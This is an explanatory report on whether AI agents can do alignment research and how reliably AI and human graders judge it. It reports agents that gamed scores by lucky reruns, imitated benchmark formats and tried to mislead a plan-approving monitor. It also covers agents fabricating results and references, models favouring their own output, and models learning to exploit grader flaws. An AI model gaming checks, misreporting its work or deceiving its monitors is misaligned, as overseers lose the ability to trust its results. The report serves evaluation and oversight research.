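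The team tried to prevent the kinds of cheating seen in April. The agents never saw the test questions. Before training a model, an agent had to write a short paper describing its method, and it couldn't change the paper after seeing the results. One AI monitor checked the code for forbidden data, and another checked that the code matched the paper.

The best methods closed between 26% of the gap, for sycophancy, and 96%, for reward hacking. Deception was near the top at 82%, and power seeking was in the lower half at 41%. Chen and colleagues then tested the methods in three further ways:

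- **A hidden benchmark.** The agents knew that there would be such a test, but they never saw it. The top-scoring method beat the untrained model on all ten failures.
- **Behavioural audits.** In the simulated audit Petri, Claude Sonnet 4.6 both invented new scenarios and judged the worst behaviour in each conversation. The chosen methods did better than the untrained model on almost every failure and length of conversation.
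- **Larger models.** The gains on the hidden benchmarks persisted in models between 1.8 and 4.7 times the size of the originals.

Some of these tests were more independent than others. For prompt injection, in which a model follows instructions planted in the data it reads, the hidden benchmark involved using software tools, unlike the benchmarks the agents had worked on. For power seeking, the hidden benchmark was a set of unseen games from the same benchmark the agents had used. The team also used the hidden benchmarks to choose which leading method to audit, so the audits are a more independent test.

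### Comparing the agents with people

For seven of the failures, the team also collected 30 ideas from 28 researchers. Each researcher had worked on technical AI safety for at least a year and had written a paper on one of the failures. They had up to eight hours to develop an idea, which the team then implemented. The agents' best method beat the best human idea on all seven failures, after an average of 6.4 hours of searching.

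Chen and colleagues do not treat this as a direct comparison. The people had to submit an idea without seeing how it performed, while the agents could test an idea, see its score and revise it. The agents' figure was also the best of roughly 150 scored methods, which inflates it because some methods score well by luck. The people may not have been the strongest researchers in the field, since researchers at leading companies have more resources and time.

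A person and an agent independently came up with the two best ideas about deception. Both ideas used the same basic approach, consistency training, and differed mainly in the refinements, which suggests that the chance to keep trying accounted for much of the difference in results. In another experiment, agents that started from a human idea did about as well as agents that chose their own direction. The trial is good evidence that agents can search efficiently for ways to raise a score, but weaker evidence that their ideas are better than those of experienced people.

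### The cheating that monitors found

After the runs, an AI monitor looked for cheating in the records of all 1,601 methods, including the agents' written reasoning. Claude Opus 4.8 reviewed the suspicious cases, and the team excluded 39 methods, or 2.4%. In 26 of them, the agent had resubmitted the same model, hoping to score higher by chance. In ten, it had written training data that imitated a benchmark's format, and in eight, it had tried to mislead the monitor that approved its plans. Some methods involved more than one kind.

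Only one of the 39 reached the top three for its problem, and that was a lucky rerun of a method that already worked well. None became a method the team reported. But the 2.4% covers only the cheating the monitor found, and the final reviewer was the same model as the agents. Chen and colleagues say that their agents weren't trying hard to avoid detection, and that more determined agents could tamper with the scoring or choose their runs selectively.

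Telling agents the rules isn't enough to stop them from gaming a score. *PostTrainBench* (2026) describes agents that trained models to do better on tests of general ability. All of the agents showed they understood the rule against training on test data, but GPT-5.1 Codex Max still repeatedly gamed the score on one benchmark.

### What a good score leaves open

Even an honestly earned score may not measure what people care about. The trial's deception benchmarks penalise a model for saying something it knows to be false. If a model stopped doing this but began leaving out facts its user needed, its score would improve, though many people would still call it deceptive. The Petri audits might not reveal the change either, because Chen and colleagues designed them to look for the same behaviour as the benchmarks in new situations.

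In one experiment, methods with similar benchmark scores differed in the audits. The team ran extra searches in which agents could use only methods that an AI judge considered novel. The resulting methods matched or beat the ordinary ones on the benchmarks. In the audits, the novel method did much better on power seeking but worse on sycophancy. The sycophancy benchmarks alone would have given no reason to prefer the ordinary method, even though it did better in the sycophancy audit. Using several benchmarks helps, since the team found that methods developed on a single one did not generalise, but people have to decide which benchmarks to combine.

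They also have to decide which side effects to accept. The trial rejected any method that clearly damaged the model's general abilities on three standard tests. All ten winning methods passed, yet Chen and colleagues report that every one made the model worse at following detailed instructions. For five of them, the drop was 9.5 to 12 points. The test had only 200 questions, so it could reliably detect only losses larger than about 11 to 13 points. The method that almost eliminated reward hacking on its benchmarks also lowered the model's mathematics score by 10 points, and whether that is acceptable depends on what the model is for.

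Another experiment was closer to how a developer might use automated researchers. Claude Sonnet 5 trained an early version of the slightly more capable Claude Opus 4.8. In about 60 hours it raised the model's alignment score to 65%, compared with 72% for the version Anthropic released. It used about 2,400 training examples, far fewer than published methods usually need. But here the agent was trying to improve the Petri score itself, so Petri could no longer serve as an independent check. A developer who wanted one would need another test the agent hadn't been trying to pass.

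The two versions of the report differ on how much a benchmark can settle. In one, Chen and colleagues write that "an objective benchmark, not a fallible human" decides whether a fix works. In the other, more guarded version, they credit benchmarks and evaluations that people specify in advance. That seems more accurate, because fallible people still choose the benchmarks. The report also lists problems that the scores couldn't cover, including failures that have no benchmark and improvements that might disappear after further training.

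### What can be checked and what remains

Common claims in alignment research differ in how far a check can settle them:

| Claim | What people can check | How they can check it | What they still have to judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| A theorem follows from its assumptions | Every step of the proof | Run it through Lean and list its axioms | Whether the formal statement matches the paper, and whether real systems satisfy the assumptions |
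| An experiment gave the reported numbers | The calculations and the role of luck | Rerun the original code several times | Whether the experiment was a good test of the idea |
| A finding holds more widely | Results on other models, tasks and data | Repeat the experiment under new conditions | Whether those conditions resemble the ones that matter |
| A training method raises a benchmark score | The score, and known ways of cheating | Use hidden questions and inspect the code | Whether the gain is worth the side effects |
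| A training method makes a model more honest | Whether the model tells particular kinds of lies | Use several benchmarks and a separate audit | Whether the tests cover what people mean by honesty |
| A research direction is worth pursuing | Early results and the record of past forecasts | Run small experiments and compare forecasts with outcomes | How much a success would matter |
| A new AI system is safe enough to deploy | Many of the individual findings | Use all of the methods above | How relevant each finding is, how their errors are linked, and what nobody has tested |

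## Can experts or AI reviewers grade open-ended research written by AI?

In Anthropic's trials, people chose the problem and how to score it before the agents started work. Agents doing open-ended research also have to decide which ideas to test, what evidence would settle the question and when to abandon an approach. No benchmark measures those decisions, so researchers have asked experts, conference reviewers and other AI models to grade the results.

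### Graders who had already answered the question

Some of the most careful expert grading comes from Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* In what they call a shadow evaluation, they gave an AI agent the main question of a paper that wasn't yet public, then asked the paper's authors to review the agent's answer as they would a conference submission. The agent couldn't look up the findings, and the graders had spent months on the same question, so they could judge the work in much more detail than an ordinary reviewer.

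They used two papers that human researchers had submitted to NeurIPS in 2026. One was about personas, the characters that language models take on, and how far people can control them. The other was about detecting when a model that makes predictions from tables meets data unlike the data it learned from. For each question, an agent running Claude Opus 4.8 had six days, $3,000 to spend on AI models, graphics processors for its experiments and access to the web. The experts gave these scores:

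| | Personas | Tabular data |
|---|---|---|
| Quality (out of 4) | 2 | 1 |
| Clarity (out of 4) | 1 | 2 |
| Significance (out of 4) | 2 | 2 |
| Originality (out of 4) | 3 | 2 |
| Overall (out of 6) | 2 | 1 |
| Reviewer's confidence (out of 5) | 4 | 5 |

An overall score of 2 means "reject" and 1 means "strong reject". David Africa, who reviewed the personas paper, called the experiments "bizarre" and thought the agent had made its choices after seeing the results. Viet Nguyen, who reviewed the other paper, objected to its main conclusion. The agent had tried a few signals from inside the model, found that they didn't work, and inferred that no such signal could. Both reviewers found the writing very hard to follow.

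The agents ran hundreds of experiments with little human help. The reviewers were impressed by the agents' literature searches and thought their first hypotheses resembled the human authors' early ideas. But the agents dropped those hypotheses after small tests on artificial or hand-picked data. The personas agent had planned 42 hours of exploration but settled on a method after five. Both agents finished with more than half of their $3,000 unspent. When Kirgis and colleagues gave the tabular question to GPT-5.6 Sol, it made many of the same mistakes, although it spent its whole budget in just over two days.

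The graders knew that an AI had written the papers, and they might have preferred their own way of answering the question. There is some evidence that scientists have this preference in *Contemporary AI lacks the imagination to diverge or negate in science* (Bao, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a study in which 6,749 scientists rated AI-generated hypotheses based on their own papers. They were more willing to adopt hypotheses that resembled their own, even though they rated these as less novel.

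This preference probably doesn't explain the two rejections, since the reviewers pointed to specific faults that other experts can check. Both papers also exceeded the NeurIPS page limit, which would have been enough for the conference to reject them without review. The preference could matter much more for a good paper that took an unfamiliar approach. Each paper got only one set of expert scores, so the study can't show whether another expert would have agreed.

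Two papers are too few to show how often agents fail at this kind of work, and the researchers already had expectations about the results. In Kapoor and Narayanan's *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research* (2026), two team members acknowledge that they are known for a particular position in the debate about self-improving AI, and say they would like to include collaborators who disagree with them in future studies. Twelve coauthors made forecasts before seeing any results, and their median estimate was a 30% chance that an agent's paper would earn at least a weak acceptance.

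Hall and Myers (2026), in *Can AI Out-Research My PhD Advisor?*, report that the newest models design better political economy studies than those a leading political scientist has published, but mostly fail to choose better questions. The agents in the shadow evaluations, by contrast, designed their studies badly. They received their questions from the human authors, so those evaluations provide little evidence of how well agents choose questions.

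### AI reviews of the same drafts

The agents could get feedback from AI reviewers while they worked. One reviewer was a separate agent that saw only the finished paper and a NeurIPS review form. It never recommended acceptance over fifteen rounds of revision.

This AI reviewer noticed many of the faults that the experts later raised. Both it and Africa complained that the personas agent seemed to have hand-picked the traits it studied. On the tabular paper, the reviewer pointed out that six hand-designed statistics had failed but other signals could still exist, which was close to Nguyen's main objection.

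But the AI reviewer was milder than the experts, usually recommending a "weak reject", and it listed the most damaging faults among many minor ones. The agents answered the minor comments and added caveats to their claims, but didn't redesign the research. They also misjudged which reviewers to believe. The Stanford Agentic Reviewer, a free public tool, had recommended accepting early drafts, and both agents cited this in their final reports even though the other AI reviewers were much more critical.

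Kirgis and colleagues point out that neither of the agents' papers was good enough to accept, so a reviewer that rejected everything would have had the same record. The steady rejections therefore don't show whether AI reviewers can tell weak research from good. To find out, researchers also have to give them good papers.

Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *How Far Are We From True Auto-Research?*, tested the Stanford tool on 100 papers that ICLR accepted in 2025 and 100 that it rejected. The tool gave the accepted papers an average of 5.59 out of 10 and the rejected ones 5.34. Human reviewers gave them 6.54 and 5.02. The comparison is biased towards the humans, because ICLR's decisions depended partly on their scores, but the tool's gap of 0.25 is small for any reviewer.

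The tool doesn't give a verdict, so Zhang and colleagues read each review and decided whether it amounted to an acceptance. By their count, the tool accepted 76% of the papers that ICLR had accepted and 52% of those it had rejected. If a conference accepts about 32% of submissions, as ICLR did that year, these figures imply a kappa of about 0.20 between the tool and the conference, compared with about 0.34 between the two NeurIPS committees in 2021. A favourable review from the tool would raise the chance that ICLR had accepted a paper from 32% to only about 41%.

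AI reviewers vary in how lenient they are. The Stanford tool accepted about half of the rejected human papers, while the reviewer in the shadow evaluations rejected every draft it reviewed. Anyone who wants to use such a reviewer needs to measure its acceptance threshold.

### What a reader of the paper cannot see

Zhang and colleagues also had agents write 117 papers in 13 areas of computer science. The Stanford tool gave Claude Code's papers an average score of 5.45, slightly above the estimated average of 5.42 for human submissions to ICLR. But the tool reviews only the manuscript. When three AI agents reviewed the same papers with access to the code and experimental records, the average fell by 0.85 for Claude Code and by 0.42 for Codex, OpenAI's coding agent.

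Some of the drop could have come from using different reviewers with a different review form. The researchers' own inspection is clearer evidence that the manuscripts had hidden faults. They compared every paper with its experimental records and looked up its references:

| Agent that wrote the papers | Papers with results that didn't match the records | Papers with fabricated references |
|---|---|---|
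| Codex (GPT-5.4) | 5% | 8% |
| Claude Code (Opus 4.6) | 31% | 36% |
| Kimi Code (K2.5) | 77% | 72% |

Codex's papers reported their results honestly but often relied on experiments that were too small. Zhang and colleagues concluded that none of the 117 papers would meet the standard of a leading conference.

Kirgis and colleagues found no such fabrication in their agents' final papers. Helper agents invented or misreported results five times, but the main agent, which had been told to double-check their work, caught all five. The difference suggests that fabrication depends a good deal on the model and its instructions, so a low rate in one system doesn't reliably predict the rate in another. The main agent's success also shows that checking results against the records is worthwhile, since even an agent can do it when told to.

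A reviewer who can't open the records has to rely on the agent's account of its own work, which is a weak basis for a grade. Owen and Bye (2026) answered their title question, *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*, with "Not yet, but it will claim otherwise" after a trial in which a metric showed the shortfall.

### Blind review and unreported failures

Blind review at a conference avoids some of the problems of shadow evaluations, because the reviewers don't know that an AI wrote the paper and usually haven't answered its question themselves. Kirgis and colleagues describe two systems whose developers tested them this way. AI Scientist-v2 wrote three papers for a workshop at ICLR in 2025, and one scored above the acceptance threshold before the developers withdrew it as planned. Zochi produced a paper that the language-research conference ACL accepted in 2025, though people helped prepare the manuscript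 and answer the reviewers.

These successes show that AI systems can sometimes satisfy conference reviewers, but they don't show how often. A developer can submit many papers and announce only those that get in. Suppose a system writes poor papers that each have a 10% chance of acceptance. If its developer submits 20 and the decisions are independent, the chance of at least one acceptance is

$$1 - 0.9^{20} \approx 0.88$$

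This would cost very little, since Zhang and colleagues spent about $9 per paper. If the developer reported all 20 submissions, readers could see that the system usually fails. AI Scientist-v2's developers disclosed how many papers they had submitted, which makes their result easier to interpret, but a success rate based on three papers is still very uncertain.

A conference reviewer may also have only a few hours and no particular stake in the question. A few hours might be enough to notice a badly chosen dataset, but the reviewer is less likely to discover that a number in the paper never came from the experiment unless they also open the code and records.

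### Hand-graded work and models that prefer their own

Employers also have to judge whether open-ended work is good enough to use. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) describes how Epoch AI gave models some of its own work, such as planning a research project or designing a chart, and judged them by the standards it applies to employees. The test covered six models and 11 tasks (Mantell and Stewart, 2026, *The Epoch Brief*).

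A score of 100% would mean that Epoch could hand the task over to the model. The two best models, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, averaged 65%. Hong and colleagues warn that this doesn't mean the task is two thirds automated, because the models may have met the easier requirements and failed the harder ones. For example, the models could suggest promising research directions but struggled to turn them into experiments someone could run.

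An error in AI-written research can look like a discovery. In a small experiment on other models, GPT-6 Astra set the output limit too low, so 22% of the runs couldn't return an answer. It then reported these failures as a key finding about what the models could do. A reviewer who read only the write-up might have found the result interesting and missed the error, which was apparent from the settings.

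Hong (2026) reports in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* that Epoch tested newer models in November, and that none of the six met the employee standard. When graded by hand, Claude Fable 5.2 averaged 17 points more than GPT-6.2 Astra, although the two were roughly level on Epoch's index of benchmark results.

The models also rated their own output above better human work. This is a serious fault in a grader, because an automated research system that kept whichever version its model rated higher could discard the better one. Epoch's staff were grading against their own house standard, so they may have somewhat favored human work in a familiar style. But if the human work was clearly better, the fault in the models' grading is still hard to dismiss.

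A study of 20 models by Jinming Yang and colleagues found that greater capability didn't reduce this self-preference bias and could make it worse, according to Tech Times' *When AI Grades AI* (2026). An independent grader should therefore at least be a different model from the author, unlike the final reviewer in Anthropic's August trial.

### AI reviewers and planted errors

AI reviewers do better when a paper contains definite mistakes. Zubeldia, Bolliet and colleagues (2026), in *Auditing AI peer reviewers*, planted 357 errors in 30 recent papers, half in astrophysics and half in machine learning, and tested 12 AI reviewing systems.

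They planted four types of error. A citation error might reverse the conclusion of an earlier paper, a numerical error might swap two digits, a mathematical error might change a plus sign to a minus, and a general error might make the abstract contradict the rest of the paper. Each error was subtle, clear or blatant. Each altered paper had one error of each type, or three errors if it had too little mathematics. Every system also reviewed an unaltered copy.

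The table shows how often some of the systems found the errors in the machine-learning papers. The short prompt was one sentence asking for a referee's report, while the long one had hundreds of lines of instructions on what to check.

| Reviewer | Citations | Numbers | Mathematics | General | All |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5, long prompt | 58% | 91% | 91% | 84% | 81% |
| Skepthical | 53% | 91% | 78% | 84% | 77% |
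| Claude Code with Opus 4.7, long prompt | 60% | 87% | 71% | 76% | 73% |
| GPT-5.5, short prompt | 29% | 80% | 78% | 69% | 64% |
| Claude Opus 4.7, short prompt | 13% | 56% | 40% | 67% | 44% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, short prompt | 0% | 4% | 11% | 29% | 11% |
| OpenReviewer-8B | 0% | 2% | 0% | 4% | 2% |

Skepthical is the researchers' own system, which combines several models with tools for checking calculations and reading cited papers. OpenReviewer-8B is a much smaller model that its developers trained on about 79,000 human reviews from ICLR and NeurIPS. It found almost no mistakes, even in its own field. Training it to imitate reviewers evidently didn't enable it to find mistakes, though a model that small might have done badly anyway.

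The number of errors found depended heavily on the model and the prompt. With the same short prompt, GPT-5.5 found almost six times as many errors as Gemini 3.1 Pro. Claude Code could run calculations under both prompts, but on the astrophysics papers it wrote programs to check the numbers only with the long prompt. The long prompt raised Claude Code's overall detection rate by 32 percentage points in astrophysics and 39 in machine learning.

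In astrophysics, requiring an AI reviewer to read the cited papers also worked better than just allowing it to. Claude Code could have downloaded those papers but never did, and it found 27% of the citation errors. Skepthical had to read them and found 47%. Skepthical had no such advantage in machine learning, perhaps because the models' training data already covered that literature well. Alignment reviewers might need to require this check, since much of the work they want checked will be too new to be in any model's training data.

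The three strongest systems found between 57% and 73% of the subtle errors. For most systems, fewer than 10% of definite criticisms of the unaltered papers were wrong. Mathematical criticisms were much less reliable. Across the leading models, 30% were false in astrophysics and 67% in machine learning, so someone still has to check them.

These detection rates are far above the 29% of major errors that *BMJ* reviewers noticed on average, but the tasks were very different. The medical reviewers had to find flaws in how a trial was designed or interpreted. Zubeldia and colleagues chose errors with a definite location and a clear right answer. They did not include missing controls, inadequate experiments or questions of importance, which mattered most to the experts who rejected the agents' papers.

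The benchmark also relies heavily on AI. One model planted the errors in each field, and a panel of three models decided whether a review had found them. The three usually agreed, but a person checked their decisions for only one paper.

Using several AI reviewers helps only if they miss different errors. GPT-5.5 with the long prompt missed 19% of the errors in the machine-learning papers, and Skepthical missed 23%. If their misses were independent, the pair would miss about 4%. The misses probably aren't independent, because Skepthical uses GPT models. AI models may also judge grant applications similarly. When Sandström and Thelwall had a range of AI models score 142 applications for Swedish medical fellowships, the correlation between two models' scores averaged 0.34, compared with 0.22 between a model's scores and the experts'. The models may have been responding to the same features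 of the text, whether or not those features mattered to the experts.

### Why matching human scores is a weak test

Many studies test an AI grader by comparing its scores with human ones. Bao and colleagues asked three models from 2025 to rate hypotheses on novelty, feasibility and the probability of being true, using the same scale that scientists used. Agreement was poor, and no correlation with the scientists' ratings exceeded 0.35. The models gave most hypotheses a score slightly above the middle of the scale, and telling them to use the extremes hardly helped. Newer models may do better.

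A low correlation is hard to interpret because people disagree with one another too. Bao and colleagues took pairs of papers from 46 conferences and checked whether different reviewers preferred the same one. The reviewers agreed 61.0% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. If scores follow a bell curve, this corresponds to a correlation of about 0.34 between two reviewers' scores, by the same formula as for grant scores and later productivity. Bornmann and colleagues found the same average correlation for journal reviewers.

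Disagreement among reviewers limits how well any grader can match a single reviewer. Even a grader that knew exactly what all reviewers' judgements had in common would have a correlation of only √0.34 (0.58) with one reviewer's scores. It would pick the same paper as that reviewer about 70% of the time, only nine percentage points more often than a second reviewer would.

Bao and colleagues trained a model on the scientists' ratings, and it predicted their preferences between biology hypotheses with 62% to 69% accuracy, depending on the quality they were rating. They point out that this is higher than the 61% for human reviewers, but that figure comes from conference reviewers comparing whole papers, so it doesn't directly measure how consistently scientists would rate hypotheses.

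A grader could also match human scores well by measuring the wrong features. Suppose that 34% of the variation in reviewers' scores is shared among them, and that half of this shared part reflects how sound the work is and half how polished it looks. If soundness and polish are unrelated, a grader that perfectly measured soundness and ignored polish would have a correlation of √0.17, or about 0.41, with a reviewer's scores. A grader that perfectly measured polish and ignored soundness would have the same correlation, so comparing their scores with a reviewer's wouldn't show which grader was measuring soundness.

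Real graders can partly match human judgments using superficial features. The model that best matched the Swedish experts did so using only titles and summaries. Its correlation with the experts was 0.33, more than half the correlation between the experts themselves. In Yang and Wang's *Ranking Agreement Does Not Reveal Paragraph-Edit Agreement* (2026), a simple program used word frequencies and counts of things like figures, equations and citations to predict which papers ICLR had accepted. Given one accepted and one rejected paper, it ranked the accepted paper higher 70% of the time, compared with 72% for a language model with three billion parameters.

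The human judgements can be mistaken or unfair. An earlier study of the Swedish fellowships found that women had to be substantially more productive than men to get comparable scores. An AI that reproduced those scores perfectly would have reproduced that bias. Reviews of machine-learning papers also contain many errors. *ReviewScore* (Ryu, Jang and colleagues, 2025) had 15 graduate students check 657 points from reviews of 40 ICLR papers. It found that 15.2% of the weaknesses reviewers listed rested on something false, and that the paper had already answered 26.4% of the reviewers' questions.

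AI models were only moderately good at spotting these mistakes, and their agreement with the students had a kappa of 0.3 to 0.4. Agreement was higher when the models judged each premise of a criticism separately, which gives some support to dividing hard judgements into smaller parts. But each premise was a factual claim that someone could check, and much of a safety assessment can't be divided into claims like that.

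Bao and colleagues also asked 26 models for hypotheses, and all of them were less likely than people to propose that something would have no effect. This could mean that automated researchers seldom set out to test whether a safety method does nothing, in which case reviewers would have to ask that question for them. The finding isn't evidence that AI reviewers are reluctant to reject papers.

### Rewriting a paper to please its grader

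If graders respond to presentation, an agent could raise its grade without improving the research. Zhang and colleagues thought the Stanford tool rewarded polished framing and plausible ideas that wouldn't have worked. Yang and Wang tried to measure the effect of wording alone. They had an AI model rewrite single paragraphs of ICLR papers to be more convincing without changing any facts, then scored the results with two small models trained to predict acceptance.

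Having a predictor choose the best of five rewrites, rather than choosing one at random, raised the paper's score by less than two points out of 100. This small effect is reassuring about one careful change to one paragraph, but it is a mild test, since an agent in training could make thousands of changes and learn which ones worked.

Keeping the facts unchanged was also hard. In a pilot, all 28 rewrites of whole papers failed the checks. Some left out a qualification, and others described planned work as completed. Agents that learn to write convincingly may therefore start to overstate their results even if they aren't trying to deceive.

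The experiment's main finding is more troubling for anyone who wants to train an agent on grades. Yang and Wang compared the simple word-counting program with the two predictors. Its rankings of whole papers had a correlation of 0.73 with those of one predictor, but its rankings of different rewrites of the same paper showed no detectable agreement with those of either predictor.

Two graders can therefore agree about existing papers and still reward different changes. If an AI grader ranked last year's alignment papers much as experts do, a developer might reasonably conclude that it was safe to train an agent on its grades. The agent would then make whatever changes the grader rewarded, even if experts saw no improvement. To check, the developer would have to ask experts to compare drafts the agent wrote before and after training. Yang and Wang tested only small models and changes of wording,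 so larger models might agree more closely when grading changes to the research itself.

### When AI helps people judge

People could keep the final decision and use AI reviewers as assistants. The AI critiques that Leike describes helped people find 50% more flaws, though the task wasn't hard for them. Some conferences already offer this kind of help. In an ICLR trial mentioned by Sandström and Thelwall, reviewers could get AI feedback on their reviews, and 27% of those who accepted it revised their reviews.

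People may also follow an assistant when they have no good reason to, so those changes aren't necessarily improvements. *Who's Aligned to Whom?*, a randomised trial by Herdagdelen, Joren and Tamkin, shows how strong this tendency can be. Fifty specialists in causal inference, the study of what causes what, analysed a dataset with the help of an AI agent and recommended whether to continue a policy. The analysis involved four decisions, each with two defensible options. For each one, a coin flip determined which option the agent favoured, and the agent made the best honest case for it. The participants didn't know about the coin flip.

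The participants chose the agent's option 86% of the time, compared with the 50% expected by chance. The agent's preference also made them 53 percentage points more likely to abandon a side they had already taken.

The agent's preference about the final recommendation had a smaller effect, of 17 percentage points, which could have been due to chance. But the earlier decisions shaped the evidence people based that recommendation on. The four coin flips alone were enough to predict 82% of the recommendations to continue or stop the policy, compared with 61% for always guessing the more common answer. The researchers hadn't planned this analysis in advance, so it is weaker evidence than the 86%.

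Most participants didn't seem to recognise how much the agent had influenced them. More than half considered the recommendation more their own than the agent's. When they explained their choices, 77% repeated the agent's arguments, but only 15% mentioned the agent.

The trial shows that experts on a panel can agree because their agents favour the same option. Suppose two experts each follow their agent 86% of the time, independently of each other. They will agree about 76% of the time if their agents favour the same option, but only 24% of the time if the agents favour opposite options. Someone who saw only the matching verdicts might think the experts had reached them separately. Following the agent wasn't necessarily a mistake, since both options were defensible, and the trial doesn't show how often experts would follow bad advice.

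This is a particular risk for an overall safety assessment. If all the experts use the same assistant, its habits could become a shared bias. Each participant in the trial heard only one side. In a debate, a second agent would argue for the other option, which might make people less likely to follow either agent automatically, but the trial didn't test that.

An AI company could run a similar trial on its own safety staff. For some ambiguous results, a coin flip would decide whether the assistant argued that the evidence was reassuring or worrying. The company could then see how often its experts reached the conclusion the assistant had argued for. If it included papers with planted errors, it could also measure whether the assistant's help made the experts more accurate.

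## How accurate must a grader be?

Graders of research disagree, miss errors and follow confident assistants, but an imperfect grade can still be useful. How accurate it has to be depends on what people do with it. They might average it with other grades, use it to pick a winner, train a model on it or count it as one of many reasons to trust a system, and each use is vulnerable to different errors.

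### Averaging several graders

If the scores of any two graders have a correlation of *r*, the average score of *k* graders has a reliability of

$$\frac{kr}{1 + (k-1)r}$$

Charles Spearman and William Brown published this formula independently in 1910. Reliability here means the correlation we would expect between the panel's average score and that of a second panel of the same size. Bornmann and colleagues found an average correlation of 0.34 between journal reviewers. A panel of three such reviewers would have a reliability of 1.02/1.68, or about 0.61. Ten would reach 0.84, so a large panel can be quite consistent even if its members agree only weakly with each other.

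But the formula counts everything the graders have in common, whether or not it has anything to do with quality. In the earlier example, where half of what graders share is a sense of soundness and half is a liking for polish, the variation in the panel's average score breaks down as follows:

| Number of graders | Variation the graders have in common | Variation that reflects soundness |
|---|---|---|
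| 1 | 34% | 17% |
| 3 | 61% | 30% |
| 10 | 84% | 42% |
| Unlimited | 100% | 50% |

Polish matters exactly as much as soundness however large the panel grows.

An error that graders share distorts a ranking only if it varies from paper to paper. If graders give every paper five points too many, the order stays the same. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) points out that picking the top-scoring candidate then works as well as it would with perfect scores. But the extra points matter to a developer who approves any system that scores above 80.

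Researchers can measure the shared errors of AI graders by giving them questions with known answers. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, asked ten AI judges, made from five small models with two prompts each, to choose the better of two responses. The errors of any two judges had an average correlation of 0.21. If *n* judges have errors with an average correlation of ρ, they provide about as much information as this number of independent judges:

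$$\frac{n}{1 + (n-1)\rho}$$

The ten judges therefore provided about as much evidence as 3.5 independent judges. In up to 28% of comparisons, Hossain and colleagues found a significant difference between two systems when they treated every vote as separate evidence, but not when they counted each question only once.

More capable judges were right more often but shared more of their mistakes. Leading models from OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI each chose correctly 91% to 93% of the time, but their errors had a correlation of 0.56, so the three were equivalent to about 1.4 independent judges. At that correlation, even an unlimited number of judges would be equivalent to fewer than two independent ones. The majority of the three was right 93.3% of the time, barely better than one judge alone.

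Using judges from different companies did little to help, because their errors were about as correlated as those of three Google models. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) also found that more accurate models share more errors, although in that study models from the same developer shared the most. Using a different type of judge may not help much either. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) compared language models with another class of judging model and found that both tended to be wrong on the same cases.

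Hossain and colleagues added five small models to a panel of six leading ones, which raised the equivalent number of independent judges from 1.9 to 3.8. But the majority vote of this mixed panel was right 91.5% of the time, slightly less often than that of the three best judges. Adding more varied judges therefore helps only if they are accurate enough. The researchers recommend measuring the judges' accuracy and shared mistakes on a small set of trusted examples before deciding how to combine their votes.

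### Picking the best of many

Automated researchers can try many methods and keep the highest-scoring one. In Anthropic's August 2026 trial, the winner was the best of roughly 150. Part of the winner's lead is luck, and that part is larger when the scores are less reliable.

Suppose each score is the method's true quality plus a random error, and both follow a bell curve. The 150 scores have an average of 50 and a standard deviation, or typical distance from the average, of 10. The highest of 150 draws from a bell curve is about 2.65 standard deviations above the average, so the winner will score about 76.5. If *r* is the reliability of a single score, the winner's expected true quality is

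$$50 + r \times 26.5$$

With a reliability of 0.34, the winner's expected quality is 59, and only 34% of the apparent gain is real. The rest is luck. With a reliability of 0.9, the expected quality is about 74, and 90% of the gain is real. Scores from a well-run benchmark probably have a reliability much closer to 0.9 than to 0.34. The calculation applies only roughly to the trial, because its agents built on one another's methods and their 150 results weren't independent.

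Even the unreliable score is useful for choosing a method. On average, its choice would have 58% of the advantage of a perfect grader's choice. The greater danger is that people expect too much of the winner. Testing the winner again on new questions corrects this, because the lucky errors that helped it win won't carry over. But if a team retests several finalists and keeps the best, the winner's new score will be inflated too.

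In this model, the share of the gain that is real is the same with ten candidates as with 150, but the risk of selecting a cheat grows with the number of candidates. Suppose one candidate in 100 exploits a flaw in the test that guarantees the top score. The chance that a search includes at least one such candidate, and so is decided by the flaw, is about 10% with ten independent candidates and 78% with 150.

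### Training against a grader

When a grader is used to pick the best candidate, a flaw in the grader matters only if some candidate already exploits it. Training with the grader can also make such exploits more common, because the model becomes more likely to repeat a behaviour each time the grader rewards it.

Suppose a model uses a trick in 1% of its answers. Those answers are all wrong, but the grader accepts them. The grader judges all other answers correctly, and 30% of those are right. It is therefore 99% accurate at the start. The developer repeatedly trains the model to imitate the answers the grader accepts. In each round, the grader accepts all the trick answers but only 30% of the others, so the odds of the trick rise by a factor of 3.3. If the model's other answers don't improve, the trick appears in 55% of answers after four rounds and 81% after five. The grader is by then only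 19% accurate, though its rules haven't changed.

Random errors can't spread like this because no behaviour reliably triggers them. Gupta and Joshi (2026), in *Checking the Checkers*, reviewed 58 studies of automatic graders and concluded that the harm an error does in training depends less on how often it occurs than on whether the model can learn to exploit it. For purely random errors, the strength of the training signal is roughly proportional to

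$$J = 1 - \text{share of bad answers accepted} - \text{share of good answers rejected}$$

A grader that makes each kind of mistake 20% of the time has a *J* of 0.6, so the model should learn more slowly but in the right direction. If *J* is zero, the model learns nothing, and if *J* is negative, it learns the wrong thing.

Some models tolerate a lot of random grading error. In one study, a model's score on a mathematics test rose from 5% to 72% even though the researchers had reversed the rewards for 40% of the questions. With correct rewards it reached 76%. But another model collapsed when they reversed only 30%. For programming tasks, *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough* (2026) reports results close to normal with 15% noise and a substantial drop at 40%.

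In *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*, Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026) trained small models to do arithmetic, using graders with deliberate faults that a model could learn to exploit. When the grader accepted any answer containing the word "Certainly", the model began its answers with that word and still did most of the arithmetic properly, but it stopped improving too early. When the required word was "python", the model wrote what looked like a computer program and made up its output. Gupta and Joshi report that its accuracy fell to 0.6%, compared with 85.6% under a correct grader.

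A lower error rate didn't always help. One grader accepted wrong answers that were slightly too high or too low. Another accepted only those that were off in one direction, so it made fewer mistakes at the start, but it produced a worse model, probably because it pushed the answers consistently in that direction. Wrongly rejecting good answers usually did less harm than wrongly accepting bad ones. When a grader rejected every answer in English, one model learned to answer correctly in Chinese.

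### What happens with realistic graders

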